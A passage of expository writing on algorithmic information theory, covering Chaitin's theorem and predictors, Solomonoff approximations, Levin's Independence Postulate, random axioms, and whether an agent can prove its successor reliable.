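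Chaitin's method also limits what a theory can prove about predictors. Suppose a program searches for a ZFC proof that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to 6,000, and prints the first such predictor it finds. With the same sizes as in the proof of Chaitin's theorem, this predictor has a complexity of at most 5,027. Another 500 bits of instructions are enough to generate its reversed sequence, which therefore has a complexity of at most 5,527. The predictor should learn this sequence, but all its guesses are wrong. This argument can be formalized in ZFC, so ZFC would prove a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, there is therefore no predictor for which it can prove this.

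The same argument works for every consistent theory that can express these statements, though the threshold depends on the theory. Legg estimates it to be on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable theories and machines. Judging by the smallest known machines that check proofs in set theory, the best bound one can demonstrate today is probably a few thousand bits. Either figure is small compared with ordinary software, since 6,000 bits is only 750 bytes.

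Legg concludes that at some point the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental. Engineers could find a very powerful predictor by experiment, but the theorem would prevent them from proving how powerful it was. Tests could not establish its power either, because a predictor that learns a sequence may still make any finite number of mistakes. The search would also need random or external input. Without it, a 2,000-bit program that designed and tested predictors would select one with a complexity of little more than 2,000 bits, too low to learn all sequences of complexity up to 6,000 bits.

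Weaker guarantees are still provable. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. Any faster-growing computable function can replace 2^n. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore practically impossible to compute. An engineer who only wants to predict data that a fast program could generate does not need the guarantee that Legg shows to be unprovable.

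Legg also applies his results to agents that seek rewards, because such agents have to predict the consequences of their actions. If an environment rewards the agent for correct guesses, the same limits apply. But if the same action always earns full reward, the agent doesn't need to predict much, so a simple agent may do well in a very complex environment.

### Approximations that never agree

The philosopher Sven Neth also argues, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023), that two common defenses of M conflict because computable approximations to M need not converge as data accumulates. Defenders reply that different versions of M do converge when critics object that M depends on the choice of universal machine, but they recommend computable approximations when critics object that M is uncomputable.

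Suppose A is a computable approximation to M whose probabilities always sum to one. By Putnam's argument, there is a computable sequence on which A never gives the next symbol a probability above one half. Another approximation, B, may allow programs more running time and so include one that prints this sequence. B then becomes almost certain of each next symbol, while A still gives it a probability of at most one half. Two people who used A and B would disagree forever despite seeing the same data.

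They could avoid this by agreeing in advance which sequences to rule out. But any choice would exclude some computable sequences, and Solomonoff's method was supposed to assume nothing beyond computability. One could also say that M gives a person's real probabilities and that the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Neth's argument then depends on whether a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior in any meaningful sense, which seems doubtful if a program could reproduce everything the agent does.

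The dilemma is a good objection to calling a computable approximation universal, but it matters less in practice. If A and B both give positive probability to every sequence that a reasonably fast program can print, both will learn any such sequence and so come to agree on it, though this may take a very long time.

### Observations as axioms

An agent's observations can serve as extra axioms, so learning can raise the limit L on the complexities it can prove. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the example of knowing the first 10,000 bits of Ω. An agent that knew them could find everything that programs shorter than 10,000 bits print and conclude that all other strings have a complexity of at least 10,000. Its limit would rise from about 5,000 to about 10,000. This doesn't contradict Chaitin's theorem, because the new axioms add 10,000 bits.

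However, the agent can't verify the bits. If they give a value of Ω that is too low, the agent will eventually discover this by running programs. If the value is too high, the agent will wait forever, as it would with false digits from the orb, and it can never tell this wait from the long one that a correct value requires.

It is also unclear where the bits would come from, since running programs gives only lower bounds on Ω. Levin proposed the Independence Postulate as a general limit on obtaining such information. It limits mutual information, roughly the number of bits by which having one string shortens the description of another. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) states the postulate this way: if an n-bit mathematical formula defines one string, and a k-bit description is enough to locate another in the physical world, the mutual information of the two strings is less than n + k plus a small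 constant.

Suppose a 1,000-bit formula defines the first 10,000 bits of Ω, and 500 bits are enough to locate a certain stone tablet. According to the postulate, the tablet contains at most about 1,500 bits of information about those 10,000 bits, whatever is written on it. Levin used the postulate to extend Gödel's theorem from programs to all physical means. If it holds, nobody can obtain a consistent theory that extends Peano arithmetic and settles every statement in its language.

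The postulate would also rule out an orb that emits the digits of Ω and an alien box that answers all halting questions, since both would be easy to locate. But the postulate is an assumption about physics, and someone who takes the aliens' story seriously has no reason to accept it. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains the corresponding theorem for computation, which is that processing a string with a program, even one that flips coins, can increase the string's information about another string only with negligible probability. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin argues that the same holds for every method of creating information about a specific mathematical sequence.

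Hutter raises the worry that evolution might have stored something like Ω in human genes, where it guides our reasoning. If so, nobody could derive an efficient intelligent program from a short formula, because the formula would lack this information. But if evolution amounts to computation with random mutations, the theorem implies that our genes are extremely unlikely to contain much information about Ω. They may well contain other information that would take a short program a very long time to find.

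### Axioms from coin flips

Complexity itself is easy to obtain. If x is a string of a million coin flips, we could add "K(x) ≥ 999,000" to ZFC as an axiom, and the chance that it was false would be below 2^(−1,000). The new theory's limit L would be nearly 200 times ZFC's.

Shen (2011), in *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, shows that randomly chosen axioms almost never help to prove a statement chosen in advance. Suppose ZFC proves that at most a fraction ε of all n-bit strings lack some property R. We pick a string x at random and add the axiom "x has R". Suppose also that for more than a fraction ε of the strings, this axiom would let us prove Goldbach's conjecture. These strings are too numerous for all of them to lack R, so ZFC proves that at least one has it. Goldbach's conjecture follows whichever one it is, so ZFC proves the conjecture without the added axiom.

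With ε = 2^(−1,000), if there is even a one-in-a-million chance of proving the conjecture this way, the conjecture is already provable in ZFC. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) gives a detailed proof for procedures that add random axioms repeatedly and choose each step based on the previous ones. Both papers use Peano arithmetic, but the argument is the same for ZFC.

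Random axioms may still shorten proofs, since the argument above combines a separate proof for each of an enormous number of strings. Bienvenu and colleagues show that if random axioms could always be removed without making proofs much longer, two classes of computational problems, NP and PSPACE, would be equal. Most computer scientists think they are different. An agent with little time could therefore benefit from coin flips even if the flips never let it prove a new result of interest.

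A carefully chosen complexity axiom is much more powerful. Let r be the first n-bit string, in alphabetical order, that has no program shorter than n bits. Programs here need not be self-delimiting. An agent that knows r can run all programs shorter than n bits until they have printed every n-bit string that comes before r. Bienvenu and colleagues show that any program shorter than n bits by at least a certain constant will run forever if it is still running at that point. The single axiom that r has no program shorter than n bits therefore settles almost as many halting questions as n bits of Ω.

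Most other axioms of this kind are far weaker. For any statement that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, one can add true complexity axioms for most strings of every length without making the statement provable. So an agent can learn a million bits and gain no ability to settle halting questions. To use r, the agent must know which string r is, and finding that out is as hard as solving the halting problem for programs of nearly n bits.

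### Can an agent prove that its successor is reliable?

A participant in an online discussion proposed using Chaitin's theorem to plan how an AI could improve itself. He compared information to mass. In his example, an agent with a 10 kg program might gather 10 kg of empirical knowledge, which would let it prove things about a 12 kg agent. It could then build the larger agent, hand over its data and shut itself down. The new agent would learn more efficiently, gather more data and repeat the process.

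Another participant objected that an agent able to prove all this about its successor would already be more powerful, and so would have no reason to replace itself. The proposer answered that the successor could compress data better and so learn more from fewer observations. This answer is reasonable because a faster learner can be useful even if it starts with no more knowledge.

The larger difficulty is the comparison with mass. The random axioms show that an agent can have a lot of information and still be unable to prove anything new of interest. A short theory can also prove facts about very long programs. For example, ZFC proves that a program halts if all it does is print a stored table of a million coin flips. Chaitin's theorem prevents ZFC from proving that this program is close to the shortest for its output, but an agent that wants a reliable successor doesn't need to know that.

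Gödel's second theorem is the more relevant obstacle. Suppose an agent and its successor both act on whatever ZFC proves. To prove that its successor will never act on a contradiction, the first agent would have to prove in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. It could prove this about a successor that uses only Peano arithmetic, even one with a program a thousand times longer, because ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Whether the proof is possible depends on the relative strength of the two theories, so a chain of agents that relied on such proofs would have to use a weaker theory at each step.

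The proposer also suggested that an agent could treat the consistency of a stronger theory as a hypothesis and become more confident in it as long as no contradiction appeared. A critic replied that some programs, such as busy-beaver machines, run for an immense time without any sign of stopping and then stop. A long search that finds no contradiction is still evidence of consistency, but its strength depends on how likely the agent thought it was that a contradiction, if one existed, would appear early. An agent that accepts such evidence can use a stronger theory without proving it consistent.

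### Belief without proof

In the game with the questioner, an agent can also do very well without proving anything. The chance that 6,000 coin flips produce a string with a program of at most 5,500 bits is below 2^(−499), or about one in 10^150. A computable agent that always passes will therefore almost certainly choose correctly, and AIXI gains practically nothing by recognising these rare strings.

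The agent can reasonably be almost certain that "K(x) > 5,500" is true because it knows how the questioner produced x, but ZFC can't prove the statement for any string. A proof would have to work from the string alone and rule out every shorter program. The agent could also bet on the statement at long odds. It would lose only if someone found a short program for x, though no observation could show conclusively that it had won.

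The difficulty is specific to finite strings. *Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random* (Calude and Hay, 2008) shows that Peano arithmetic can prove the randomness of each infinite random sequence that a program can approach from below, such as Ω, if the proof uses a suitable description of the sequence.

The agent's confidence would be misplaced if the questioner chose the string in another way. Someone who had the agent's program could choose the first 6,000-bit string on which the agent passes, and the agent would lose the reward for a successful search. If the agent suspected this, it could try to run the questioner's program to find out how the string was chosen. But then each program would be running the other, as with the players in Matching Pennies, and neither would finish.
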